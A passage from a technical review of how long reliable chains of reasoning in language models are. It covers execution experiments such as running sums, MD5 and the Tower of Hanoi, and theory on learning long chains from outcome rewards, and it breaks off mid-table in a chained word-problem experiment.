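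Serval then added 10 to the position in one of the model's own replies. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number and never corrected it. When a reminder of the last correct number came before each later message, all 20 runs returned to the right count within two steps. This failure differs from self-conditioning because the model kept adding one correctly, but its final count was still wrong. This failure fits the assumption behind pⁿ that a single mistake makes the final answer wrong.

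The same counter also failed in every run when a block of irrelevant text came before each record. Per-step accuracy measured without irrelevant text may therefore be much higher than accuracy with it.

### How long the chains have become

Sinha and colleagues measured the record of more than 2,000 steps by giving the model all the words at once and letting it reason before replying with the total. They searched for the largest number of words at which the model's total was correct at least 80% of the time.

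| Model (2025) | Steps in one answer at 80% success |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | over 100 |

Without a chain of thought, none of the models tested, including Kimi K2 with about a trillion parameters, handled more than six words. If errors were independent and equally likely at every step, GPT-5's result would imply about one error in 10,000 steps and Claude 4 Sonnet's about one in 1,900. These estimates are rough because the researchers ran each frontier model only 20 to 50 times.

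The numbers are also higher than the actual depth of the chains, because a model can do some of the additions in parallel. The researchers therefore repeated the test with products of 2×2 matrices, which probably require a long sequence of steps. Models that answered immediately couldn't multiply even two matrices. As before, thinking first helped substantially.

*Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (Pai and Xian, 2026) used a calculation with no such shortcut, the MD5 algorithm. MD5 turns a message into a 128-bit code by scrambling four 32-bit numbers in 64 rounds, each using the result of the one before. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b had to carry out the algorithm by making 196 calls to software tools. The tools did the arithmetic, and the model had to make the calls in order and copy the numbers correctly from one to the next.

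On one provider's servers, 34 runs produced a code, and 21 of these (62%) were exactly right. If accuracy is the same on every call, that success rate implies about 99.75% accuracy per call. Another 71 runs never produced a code. Some of them looped or stopped early, and others were development runs that the researchers had aborted. If all 71 count as failures, the success rate falls to 20% and the accuracy per call to about 99.2%. The true reliability is probably between these figures, so the runs are good evidence that the model can do the task but don't give a good estimate of how often it succeeds.

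In a harder version, a second copy of the model did the arithmetic instead of the tools, using a majority vote over three samples. The two copies still computed the code correctly in some runs. Most failures came from the copy that had to carry the numbers from step to step, as in the running-sum experiment.

Success with gpt-oss collapsed when the software removed the model's earlier reasoning from its context. Moving the same text into the visible replies didn't help, and those runs usually failed within the first 12 to 24 calls. The thinking Qwen3 models, however, did well without their earlier reasoning. gpt-oss may have learned during training to rely on text in the reasoning part of its context. The same network can have a very short or a fairly long horizon, depending on the software around it.

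### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, drew a much more pessimistic conclusion from four puzzles. The researchers, at Apple, tested reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini:

- **Tower of Hanoi:** move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With N disks this takes at least 2ᴺ − 1 moves.
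- **Checker Jumping:** swap two rows of checkers by sliding and jumping, which takes (N + 1)² − 1 moves for N checkers of each colour.
- **River Crossing:** take pairs of people across a river in a small boat without leaving anyone in forbidden company.
- **Blocks World:** rearrange stacks of blocks into a given pattern.

On every puzzle, accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond some size. Close to that size, the models also began to write less reasoning, although they were well below their output limit. Giving them the solution algorithm for Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping made almost no difference. The researchers concluded that the models lack a general ability to solve such problems.

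*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by the AI model Claude Opus, attributed the models' failures to the experiment's design. At about ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room to list the moves for only 12 or 13 disks, and models sometimes wrote that they were cutting a list short to save space. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three, so the experiment had given models zeros on impossible puzzles. Lawsen also asked several models for a program that prints the moves for 15 disks. Their accuracy was very high, but there were too few trials to estimate it reliably.

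Shojaee and colleagues at Apple accepted part of this criticism. In a revised version, they dropped Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. Their main finding holds after both changes. Models began to fail at seven or eight disks, far below the output limit, and on eight disks the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255. Lawsen concedes that the collapse comes well before the limit and suggests that models stop too early, but stopping early can't explain an illegal move in the middle of a list.

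Random sampling didn't cause the failures either. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18% of eight-disk puzzles and failed at nine disks with random sampling, but it failed at eight disks without it.

A constant error rate per move doesn't fit the results either. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved five-disk puzzles, which take 31 moves, almost every time. If it solved 95% of them, a constant error rate would mean a success rate of about 66% on eight disks, but almost all the solutions in its reasoning at that size were wrong. It also got past move 100 with 10 disks but failed before move 50 with 12. The error rate per move must have depended on the size of the puzzle.

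Sinha and colleagues read the Tower of Hanoi failures as failures of execution, because the models follow the right plan for many moves before they go wrong. Supplying the algorithm didn't help, as it should have if planning were the obstacle, which supports this reading. Lawsen's programs also support it, although a model could have memorized such a well-known program. Length can't explain the River Crossing failures, since models failed with just three pairs, where the solution has 11 moves, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first mistake around move 4. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that worked examples of this puzzle are rare on the web, which would make these mostly failures of planning.

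The experiment shows that these models could not reliably list a few hundred moves in one answer. It is weak evidence about whether they could work out the correct moves.

### A million steps by voting

A few months later, *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used the same puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. The researchers solved it with no mistakes using gpt-4.1-mini, a small model without a thinking mode. Each call to the model handled only one move. It received the rules, a general strategy, the current position and the previous move, and had to return the next move and the resulting position, which a program passed to the next call.

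Every call therefore started with a short, clean context, which removes both self-conditioning and the harm from length. In preliminary tests, the error rate per move stayed about the same as the number of disks grew. The moves of a large puzzle are apparently no harder than those of a small one. Producing them in one long list seems to be hard, particularly if the model doesn't write down the position after each move.

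An error rate around 1 in 1,000 would still ruin a million-step task. Meyerson and colleagues therefore sampled several answers for each move and accepted the first one to get k votes ahead of every other. Suppose that each sample is right with probability p and that there is only one possible wrong answer. Each extra vote of lead multiplies the odds that the leader is right by p/(1 − p), so the accepted answer is right with probability

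1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

With p = 0.999 and k = 3, the error rate per move falls from one in a thousand to about one in a billion. Raising the formula to the power s gives the chance of completing s steps. Solving for k shows that a target success rate t requires a lead of about

k = ln(s / ln(1/t)) / ln(p/(1 − p)),

rounded up. The number of steps appears only inside a logarithm, so a thousand times more steps adds a fixed amount to the lead. These are the values for a 95% chance of finishing without an error:

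| Accuracy of one sample (p) | Lead for 1,000 steps | Lead for 1 million steps | Lead for 1 billion steps | Samples per step at 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 0.99 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 8 | 11 | 10 |
| 0.6 | 25 | 42 | 59 | 210 |

The total cost grows like s ln s, only slightly faster than the length of the task. The experiment used a lead of 3 and cost about $3,500, or a third of a cent per move, according to a web summary, *Ingest*.

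This method requires a vote after every step. If each call produced m moves and the votes were for whole blocks, two samples would agree on the right block only if both got all m moves right. The computation needed would then grow roughly as 1/pᵐ⁻¹, where p is the accuracy per move. At 99% accuracy, blocks of 1,000 moves would take about 23,000 times as much computation as single moves.

Voting also requires the right answer to be more common than any single wrong one, though it doesn't need a majority. An answer that appears in 40% of samples will usually win if the other 60% is spread over many different mistakes. But if 45% of samples make the same mistake, that mistake will probably win, and more votes make this more likely. If only these two answers compete, the right one wins 41% of the time when voting stops at a lead of 3 votes, and 24% when it stops at a lead of 10.

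This has to hold at every step, so a high average accuracy isn't enough. A chain with 999,999 easy steps and one step where most samples agree on a wrong answer will almost always fail. *LEAD* (2026), which also put the solution strategy in the prompt, found that errors in long algorithmic puzzles concentrate on a few hard steps. Similarly, seven of the longer MD5 runs skipped exactly rounds 40 to 47, and all seven failed. Repeated sampling would do little to correct such a mistake if most samples made it.

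In a trial on 10,000 random moves, Meyerson and colleagues found no move that the model got wrong in both of two runs. But with an error rate near 1 in 1,000, independent errors would coincide only about 0.01 times in such a trial, so it could have revealed hard moves only if there were fairly many of them. In the full run, more moves had two wrong answers than independent errors would produce, and one move took 18 rounds of voting. Discarding answers that were too long or wrongly formatted reduced these repeated errors, because such answers often came from confused reasoning.

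Sinha and colleagues had found that voting helped much less in the running-sum task, where taking majority votes over Gemma3 12B's answers barely improved the horizon. This doesn't contradict the million-step result, because all of their samples shared the same long history, including any mistakes in it. In the version with two words per turn, the model without a chain of thought was also usually wrong, and voting can't correct a step that most samples get wrong.

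Tower of Hanoi is about as favourable a case as one could choose. A short description of the current position contains everything relevant about the past, and the next move follows from a simple rule. The steps are similar to each other, and votes are easy to count because two answers either match exactly or don't. The researchers also knew every correct move in advance, so they could measure p and choose k before paying for the full run. A program written by people divided the task into steps and passed the position from each step to the next. The million-step horizon therefore belongs to the whole system, in which the model's part was to carry out single steps reliably, several million times.

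The researchers have begun to let models split up the problems as well. In a preliminary version, some model calls propose ways to split a problem and others vote on the proposals. This has given promising results on multiplying large numbers, but multiplication has a standard procedure. The researchers leave open whether there are important problems that nobody can find a suitable way to split.

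### When nobody supplies the plan

Real tasks usually don't come with a list of steps. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) examined agents that had to choose their own steps in fully predictable environments. Agents that picked whichever next step looked best made short-sighted choices early and rarely recovered. Agents that looked ahead and compared whole paths stayed on a correct path longer and recovered more often.

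Per-step accuracy doesn't easily capture errors of this kind, because an agent can carry out every step correctly and still be on the wrong path. Checking each step for slips would find nothing. Voting may not help either, since several samples can easily agree on the same attractive but short-sighted choice.

The number of steps a model can carry out also depends on the kind of task. According to *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026), agents that act in a physical or simulated space can break down abruptly after a handful of actions, while agents that use websites can handle a similar number. A horizon of 2,176 additions is therefore a poor guide to how many steps of a research project a model could complete.

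The tests can be too harsh as well as too easy. In the running-sum task and Tower of Hanoi, one wrong step counts as failure, even if the model would have noticed it later. Sinha and colleagues describe progress on the running-sum task as necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks. It may not even be necessary when a model can use a program for the repetitive steps, as Lawsen's models did for Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks.

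## Theory of learning from a reward on the final answer

In reinforcement learning with an outcome reward, the model has to find the right steps by trying them, whereas a test of execution can give it the plan in the prompt. Theorists have worked out when such a reward is enough for simplified models to learn from. The model has to receive rewards often enough, and right steps have to lead to a reward more often than wrong ones do.

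### How often an attempt earns a reward

Apart from lucky guesses, a model with per-step accuracy p earns a reward on an n-step problem with probability pⁿ. GRPO learns only from groups that contain both successes and failures. If single attempts succeed with probability q, the chance that a group of k attempts is mixed in this way is

1 − qᵏ − (1 − q)ᵏ,

a formula that Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, use to study the choice of group size. For groups of 16 attempts, the chances are:

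| Accuracy per step (p) | 10 steps | 50 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 37% | 0.00003% | about 0 |
| 0.9 | 99.9% | 8% | about 0 |
| 0.99 | 80% | nearly 100% | 10% |

At 70% accuracy per step, only about one attempt in 56 million gets all 50 steps right. Easy problems also waste some computation, because at 99% accuracy per step, a fifth of the groups of attempts on 10-step problems contain no failure.

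A group of 16 attempts gives a signal at least half the time once the pass rate reaches about 4%. On a long chain of n steps, this requires an error rate per step below roughly 3.2/n. Succeeding on half of all attempts would require an error rate below 0.7/n, so training can start at an error rate four or five times higher than that. Increasing the group size to 1,024 raises the limit only to about 7.3/n, so 64 times as much sampling allows a bit more than twice the error rate.

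This is probably the best argument for the popular account of reasoning models. For problems of a given length, the training signal does go from almost nothing to plenty over a narrow range of per-step accuracy. But the calculation leaves out luck. If the answer is yes or no, half of all failed chains still end in the right answer. Nearly every group then contains both right and wrong answers, but most of the rewards have nothing to do with whether the steps were correct.

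### When a reward favours the right step

Barzilai and colleagues analysed what a reward teaches about a single step. Their model has a fixed set of skills, each of which produces one definite next token from the text so far. At each position in the chain, the model picks a skill at random, and training adjusts the probabilities. They define the task-advantage ratio of a skill at a given position as

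ρ = P(success if the model picks this skill here) / P(success if it picks another).

They train only on successful attempts. Training then makes a skill more likely if successful attempts use it more often than attempts in general do, which is the case exactly when ρ is above 1. The expected change in the skill's score (the number that the network converts into a probability) is proportional to

P(picked, given success) × (1 − P(picked)) × (1 − 1/ρ).

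The last factor sets the direction in which the score changes, and the other two set the speed. The score hardly changes when the model almost never or almost always picks the skill.

Suppose that the right skill at every position has a ratio of at least 1 + α, that every wrong skill has a ratio below 1, and that this stays true as the model improves. Barzilai and colleagues prove that training then finds the right chain in a number of updates that grows like (1 + 1/α) × n², up to a logarithmic factor. The number of updates also rises steeply if the model starts with a low probability of picking some of the right skills. In their proof, the number of successful attempts per update grows like n² as well. Doubling the length of the chain therefore takes about 4 times as many updates and 16 times as many successful attempts in total, which is far slower than exponential growth.

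Their exponential case is parity, where the input is a string of d bits, each +1 or −1, and the answer is the product of the bits in some unknown subset. The model goes through the string and decides whether to include each bit. Any wrong subset gives the right answer exactly half the time, even if it differs from the correct subset by only one bit. A correct decision about one bit therefore helps only if the other d − 1 decisions are also correct. For a model that starts by deciding at random, α is 1/2ᵈ⁻¹, or about 1 in 560 trillion for 50 bits.

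Half of all attempts succeed here, and almost every group of 16 contains both successes and failures, but the successes carry almost no information about which bits to include. Barzilai and colleagues think such problems are unlikely in practice, because a wrong step in ordinary reasoning usually lowers the chance of a right answer. If each wrong step multiplies that chance by a factor λ, then α is (1 − λ)/λ at every position and doesn't shrink as the chain gets longer.

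### A two-step example with a trap

Even a short chain can go wrong. In an example from the same paper, the prompt is a single digit, 1 or 2, with equal probability. The model writes two more digits, and its only skills are writing a 1 and writing a 2. The right procedure is to write 1 twice, because the checker accepts "1, 1" after either prompt. It accepts "2, 2" only if the prompt was 1, and never accepts one of each.

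Let p be the probability that the model writes a 1, the same for both steps at the start.

| What the model writes | Probability | How often it is right | Rewarded attempts at p = 0.4 | Rewarded attempts at p = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | p² | always | 16% | 9% |
| 2, 2 | (1 − p)² | half the time | 18% | 24.5% |
| one of each | 2p(1 − p) | never | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1 | | 34% | 33.5% |

At p = 0.4, the share of rewarded attempts that use a 1 is 16/34, or 47%. This is more than 40%, so training makes the model write 1 more often. At p = 0.3, the share is 9/33.5, or 27%, which is less than 30%, so training makes it write 1 less often. In general, p rises if

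p² / (p² + (1 − p)²/2) > p.

Multiplying out and dividing by p gives p > p² + (1 − p)²/2. Moving p² to the left gives p(1 − p) > (1 − p)²/2, and dividing by 1 − p leaves p > (1 − p)/2, or p > 1/3. Above one third, training ends with a model that is always right. Below it, the model ends up always writing "2, 2" and is right half the time. (The proof is for very large batches. With small ones, chance could push a model that starts near one third either way.)

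The two starting models in the table have nearly the same pass rate, 34% and 33.5%, but training moves them in opposite directions. A base model's pass rate therefore doesn't show whether outcome rewards will teach it the right procedure.

The trap depends on a simplification that probably doesn't hold for real models. In this theory, the choice of skill depends only on the position in the chain, not on the prompt. If it could also depend on the prompt, the model would learn to write "1, 1" after a 2, where nothing else earns a reward. Either pair earns a reward after a 1, so the model would then always be right. A real model could still fall into a similar trap if it couldn't distinguish problems where a shortcut works from those where it fails.

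The n² bound also doesn't count the failed attempts made while the program resamples each prompt until one passes the check. With 70% accuracy per step over 50 steps, and if an attempt passes only when every step is correct, each success would take about 56 million attempts at the start of training. Ordinary policy-gradient training doesn't resample. Its updates point in the same direction on average, but their size is multiplied by the pass rate, so training is very slow when the pass rate is this low.

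Successes are easier to find when an attempt with wrong steps can still reach the right answer. If each wrong step halves the chance of a right answer, the pass rate in this example rises to about 1 in 3,400. If each wrong step reduces that chance by only a tenth, the pass rate rises to 22%. But a success then gives less information about any single step. The factor 1 + 1/α rises from 2 in the first case to 10 in the second, and the batch size in the proof grows with the square of this factor.

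### Why short problems help

In the task that Ran-Milo and colleagues studied, the model also gets many rewards by luck. The prompt lists, in any order, the links of two separate chains of n points each, and names a starting point on one of them. The model names one point after another until it reaches the end of either chain, and it gets a reward if that chain contains the starting point. A model that chooses points at random is right half the time.

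Their proof turns on long jumps, moves that change the distance to the end of a chain by two or more. After a long jump, the symmetry of the task makes both ends equally likely, so the reward becomes a coin flip. A simplified calculation shows why distance matters so much. Suppose that the model moves forward with probability f and that any other move leads to a coin flip. If it starts m steps from the end, its success rate is

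1/2 + fᵐ/2.

At f = 0.6, raising f by one percentage point raises the success rate by about 0.6 points from two steps away but by only about 0.0006 points from 20 steps away, so the longer problem provides about a thousandth of the signal.

Ran-Milo and colleagues prove that if every training example starts at least a fixed fraction of the chain's length from the end, the model's behaviour hardly changes until training has run for a time exponential in n. If a share c of the examples start within a few steps of the end, the probability of a forward step reaches 1 − ε after training time of order n²/(cε²). This holds at every point, including points farther from the end than any in the training data. Completing a path of n steps reliably requires ε of around 1/n, so the bound grows like n⁴.

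The theorem on successful learning also requires, oddly, that no examples are of intermediate length. Ran-Milo and colleagues think this condition comes from their method of proof, since training also worked in experiments that included such examples.

They also found that training leads to an efficient method, although the reward doesn't require one. A model that mostly steps backward and only slowly drifts to the right end can earn almost the full reward. Under the theorem's conditions, training instead produces a model that walks straight to the end.

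They then tried real language models on systems of equations in which some variables depend on others. The model had to find the value of one variable, and the reward depended on the final answer and on following a set format. They used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model, and a model of similar design that they had pretrained on worked solutions to easier problems of the same kind. They tested both only on the hardest problems, at difficulty 15 for Qwen and 20 for the pretrained model.

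| Training problems | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Specially pretrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Only the tested difficulty | 52.9% | 43.2% |
| Even mixture from 1 up to the tested difficulty | 96.2% | 84.8% |
| Even mixture from 1 up to a lower difficulty (10 and 17) | 91.6% | 78.7% |

The first model did much better on problems of difficulty 15 when it was trained on problems of difficulty 10 or lower than when it was trained on problems of difficulty 15. Easy problems still helped in a further experiment that fixed the number of difficulty levels and the share of the hardest problems, so variety alone doesn't explain the result. Training only on very easy problems also failed.

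These results support the advice to mix in easy problems more strongly than they support the claim that learning is intractable without them. A model that gets around half of the hardest problems right already has many correct answers to learn from, unless many of them are lucky guesses.

The theory assumes that every point on a path is equally hard and that the model starts out more likely to move forward than backward at each one. Real problems are most likely to differ from the theory in this symmetry. A long proof may depend on one step where the model usually goes wrong, and the model wouldn't learn that step from shorter proofs that don't include it.

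### The relay from easy to hard problems

*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) studies how long the move from short problems to long ones takes. The task resembles the cup-shuffling problem. The prompt lists a number of operations, and at each step the model has to find the right one and apply it to the current state. The part of the network that applies an operation is already nearly perfect and stays fixed, so training only has to teach the model to find the right operation.

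At the start of training, the model pays equal attention to every operation in the prompt. If there are few operations, the right one influences the output enough for the model to do better than chance, and outcome rewards can improve it from there. If the list of operations is more than twice a certain critical length, the model can only guess among the d possible states. The gradient, which determines how training changes the parameters, is then exponentially small in the length of the chain. Supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions avoids this problem because every step provides its own training signal.

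Training on a mixture of lengths can also get past it. Huang and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, the gradient from problems with n steps is proportional to about

pⁿ × (1 − p),

where p is the accuracy per step. (More exactly, they use the gap between the probability of the right next state and that of an unrelated one, which is almost the same when there are many states.) The first factor is tiny when the model rarely finishes a problem, and the second is tiny when there is little left to learn. The table ignores the fact that longer prompts also spread the model's attention more thinly.

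| Accuracy per step (p) | 5 steps | 15 steps | 45 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.050 | 0.0014 | 0.00000003 | about 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.059 | 0.021 | 0.0009 | about 0 |
| 0.98 | 0.018 | 0.015 | 0.008 | 0.0000008 |
| 0.999 | 0.0010 | 0.0010 | 0.0010 | 0.0006 |

At 70% accuracy, nearly all of the signal comes from the 5-step problems. They raise the accuracy until the 15-step problems contribute, which then help make the 45-step problems learnable. Huang and colleagues call this an implicit curriculum, because nobody has to arrange the problems in order. If the training set contained only 5-step and 500-step problems, the signal from the 5-step problems would shrink long before the 500-step problems contributed anything. Accuracy would keep rising slowly, but the success rate on the 500-step problems would stay near zero for a long time.

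They prove this for mixtures in which each length is R times the one before. Let C be the constant that sets the critical length. When R is large, the wait between mastering one length and making visible progress on the next grows like dᶜ⁻¹. When R is a moderate constant, the exponent is at most

(1 − C/(C + R)) × C − 1.

If C were 10, the exponent would be 9 for large jumps, at most 4 for R = 10 and at most about 0.7 for R = 2. Both kinds of wait also include a common factor that depends on the learning rate and the longest problem. Once the success rate on a new length reaches 1%, it climbs to 99% comparatively quickly. This looks like a sudden new ability, although accuracy per step has been improving all along.

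This also fits the theorem about short paths. In both papers, short problems are eventually enough to make long ones learnable in polynomial time, but learning the long ones can take a very long time if there are no problems of intermediate length.

In a small experiment, a one-layer attention model trained on a mix of problems of length 5, 15 and 45 progressed smoothly from one length to the next. When the mix contained only lengths 5 and 35, the success rate on the length-35 problems stayed near zero throughout training.

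Huang and colleagues then used GRPO to train two Qwen models to multiply pairs of N-digit numbers. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, trained on one length at a time, reached over 90% accuracy within 100 updates on three or four digits, but was still at zero on five digits after 1,000 updates. The larger Qwen3-4B-Base learned to multiply four-, five- and six-digit numbers and generalized to numbers of up to nine digits. The critical length therefore depends on the model.

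For mixtures, they compared closely spaced lengths with widely spaced ones:

| Model | Closely spaced digits | Widely spaced digits |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 3, 6, 9 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 4, 6, 10 | 4, 10, 18 |

With close spacing, accuracy on each length began to improve soon after accuracy on the previous one, and even the longest length reached a clearly nonzero accuracy. With wide spacing, accuracy plateaued for a long time, and it stayed at zero on the longest length until the end. These runs are better evidence for the stall than for the sudden rise that should follow it. The comparison is also easier to interpret for the smaller model, since both of its mixtures stop at nine digits. For the larger model, 18-digit multiplication may simply have been too hard, since the school method takes 324 single-digit products, compared with 100 for ten digits.

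The theory equates difficulty with length, which Huang and colleagues call a major limitation. Hard problems in mathematics or programming often need rarer skills as well as more steps, or require planning and search. A smooth range of lengths would not help a model learn a skill that appears only in the hardest problems.

### What the base model must already cover

These results all depend on how much probability the base model gives to correct solutions. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) measures this with a coverage coefficient, the largest ratio between a response's probability under the best policy and its probability under the base model. The best policy is the one that earns the most reward after a penalty for diverging from the base model.

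When the reward depends only on whether the answer is right and the penalty is weak, this policy produces correct responses in the same relative proportions as the base model and almost no incorrect ones. The coefficient is then about 1 divided by the base model's pass rate on the hardest prompt. If that prompt takes 50 steps and can't be answered by a lucky guess, the coefficient is about 190 at 90% accuracy per step and about 56 million at 70%.

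Foster and colleagues count separately how many responses an algorithm samples and how many it sends to the checker. Deliberate exploration can keep the number of checks small however poor the coverage is. But they prove that unless an algorithm in their framework checks a large fraction of all possible responses, it must in the worst case sample about as many responses as the coverage coefficient, up to a cap that depends on the strength of the drift penalty.

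In the proof, a single prompt has a single good response, which the algorithm has to find. The algorithm can search through settings of the model's parameters, which takes time exponential in the number of parameters, or it can sample from the base model until the good response appears.

Their own algorithm, SpannerSampling, samples many responses but sends a pair to the checker only if its features differ enough from those of earlier pairs. This helps when checking takes a lot of time or compute, as with some formal proofs. It helps much less on ordinary mathematics problems, where checking against an answer key takes very little of either.

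A learner can need far fewer samples if it can return to a partial response and explore from there. Under some further assumptions, the number of samples then depends on token-level coverage instead of coverage of the whole response. At 70% accuracy per step, a 50-step chain would take roughly one or two tries at each step instead of 56 million tries at the whole chain.

For mathematical convenience, Foster and colleagues assume that the model's internal features are fixed and that training only reweights them, as if it changed just the last layer. This is probably where real training differs most from the theory. The worst case also contains only one prompt, so the algorithm has no easier problems to learn from. In the relay of Huang and colleagues, easy problems raise the pass rate on hard ones, so a base model may cover a hard problem very badly at first and still learn to solve it later.

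Training can also reduce coverage. Suppose a model solves a problem half the time and uses a rare but valid method in 1% of its attempts. By a formula from Plyusov and colleagues, a group of eight attempts has about a 92% chance of giving a signal without containing the rare method. The update then raises the probability of the methods in the sample and can lower that of the rare one. This risk is greatest for groups of intermediate size, because very small groups often give no signal and very large groups usually contain the rare method.

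Plyusov and colleagues simulated learning with 128,000 possible answers, 10,000 of them correct. The total probability of a correct answer rose for every group size, but with medium-sized groups it became concentrated on fewer correct answers. With eight attempts per group, Qwen2.5-7B's average pass@256 on mathematics rose from 64.1% to 70.3% when they gave less weight to groups with many successes. The simulation treats answers as unrelated, but a real network uses the same parameters for similar solutions, so a rare method might survive because it resembles a common one.

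### Steps that next-token training fails to learn

Pretraining and fine-tuning on text can fail to teach a model the crucial step. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) studies a graph in which several arms spread out from a centre. Given all the links and the far end of one arm, the model has to write the path from the centre to that end.

During next-token training, the model always has the correct earlier points in its context. Given the first point on the arm, it can find each later one by looking up the next link. Only predicting the first point requires working out which arm leads to the target. Bachmann and Nagarajan call the lookup a "Clever Hans" cheat, after the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) describes one such training run. The model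 learned the starting point first, then the target, then the points it could look up. On new graphs, its accuracy on the first point of the arm never rose above chance.

To test whether the cheat was interfering with learning, Bachmann and Nagarajan removed the rest of the path and trained GPT-2 Large to predict only the difficult point.

| Graph | Accuracy on the first point | Chance |
|---|---|---|
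| 2 arms of length 5 | 50.2% | 50% |
| 2 arms of length 20 | 50.4% | 50% |
| 5 arms of length 5 | 18.9% | 20% |
| 10 arms of length 5 | 10.4% | 10% |
| 20 arms of length 5 | 4.5% | 5% |

The model failed even when it was trained directly on the correct answer. The cheat caused this failure by making every other point so easy that the model could learn about planning only from this one, which was too hard to learn on its own.

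Coverage doesn't capture this problem. On a graph with five arms, a model that guesses the first point and looks up the others is right a fifth of the time, so 97% of groups of 16 attempts would contain both successes and failures. But a reward provides less information about the first point than the label did, and the label wasn't enough for the model to learn it. There is little reason to expect an outcome reward to work better if the model must still write the path directly.

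The model could do much better if it were allowed to write intermediate steps first. It can start from the target, look up one link at a time back to the centre, and then write the path in the right order, so that no step requires looking far ahead. Ran-Milo and colleagues trained a Qwen model that learned a similar method for chains of equations. In 98 of the 100 correct solutions they examined, it traced the chain backward and then calculated forward.

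The training examples in the graph task contain only a path, without the search that found it. This is the condition real training data are most likely to violate, because textbooks and forum posts often include some of the search that led to an answer. A language model may therefore have trained on examples of the backward method before reinforcement learning begins.

### When feedback on each step helps

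Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that, in a standard setting, the number of attempts needed to learn from a score for the whole attempt is at most a polynomial factor, in the length of the chain, larger than the number needed to learn from a score for every step.

The method turns total scores into step scores by fitting a function to a set of attempts with known totals. The function gives each step a score, so that the scores along every attempt add up to its total. A learning algorithm that needs step scores can then use the fitted ones. For a given coverage, the number of attempts needed for a fixed accuracy grows as n³.

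When many attempts pass through the same positions in different combinations, wrong step scores lead to wrong totals. Without this overlap, errors could cancel, since the function could rate one step too high and another too low and still get every total right. Suppose two openings, A and B, lead to the same position and are followed by the same ending, C. The difference between the totals for A–C and B–C is then exactly the difference between the openings.

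The data need to cover only the individual moves, which can be far fewer than the possible paths. In a task of 50 steps with ten positions at each step, where any position can lead to any position at the next step, there are about 10⁵⁰ paths but only about 5,000 different moves.

For a language model, however, the position is usually the whole text so far. Two different openings never lead to the same position, because each opening remains part of the text. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that here, covering the moves amounts to covering whole attempts. The assumption of shared positions therefore fails in ordinary chains of thought. It is more reasonable when a short summary replaces the history, as in the million-step Tower of Hanoi run.

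The theorem also applies only to a fixed set of attempts and does not address how hard it is to find successful ones. So it is compatible with the result of Huang and colleagues that models learn chains from worked solutions even when outcome rewards give almost no gradient on those chains. However, the theorem does imply that where positions are shared and the data cover them, a large advantage for process rewards probably comes from the algorithm rather than from a lack of information in the outcomes.

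Developers can score a reasoning step by sampling continuations from it. Jia and colleagues prove that using the share of continuations that succeed as the score can lead to a worse policy, even if the estimates are exact. A safer score is the advantage, which is the success rate after a step minus the success rate before it.

A two-step problem shows the difference. Suppose the first step can be X or Y. After X, every continuation succeeds 90% of the time. After Y, one continuation always succeeds and another always fails, and the current model picks between them at random. The best plan is Y followed by the continuation that always succeeds.

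| Plan | Sum of success rates | Sum of advantages | True success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, then anything | 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8 | (0.9 − v) + 0 = 0.9 − v | 90% |
| Y, then the good continuation | 0.5 + 1.0 = 1.5 | (0.5 − v) + 0.5 = 1.0 − v | 100% |

Here v is the model's success rate before the first step. Adding up success rates favours X, because the sum counts a promising position again at every later step. Adding up advantages instead cancels the intermediate success rates and leaves only the final success rate minus v, so the sum favours the right plan.

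## Training experiments on constructed tasks

In theory, whether outcome rewards can teach a model longer chains of reasoning depends heavily on what the model can already do. Its existing abilities are usually hard to establish because researchers rarely know what the pretraining text contained. Some researchers therefore build their own problems, so they know which skills a model had before reinforcement learning and how many steps each problem takes.

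### Chaining short problems into long ones

*H1* (Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues, 2025) builds long problems by chaining grade-school word problems from GSM8K, so that each answer supplies a number in the next problem. In one chain, Weng earns $10 from babysitting, Betty is saving for a wallet that costs ten times that amount, and the $5 she still needs becomes the number of pages in a letter James writes. The prompt lists the problems in order, and the reward depends only on the last answer. Each step is a whole word problem. A typical GSM8K problem takes about four operations in sequence, so a chain of five takes about 20.

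The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct in five stages, first on single problems, then on chains of two, and so on up to five. Each stage had 200 training problems and 200 updates. Three other runs used the same amount of computation without stages.

| Training | 1 problem | 2 problems | 3 problems | 4 problems | 5 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.8% | 35.1% | 20.1% | 6.7% | 3.6% |
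| Single problems only | 86.8% | 37.1% | 21.4% | 6.7% | 3.9% |
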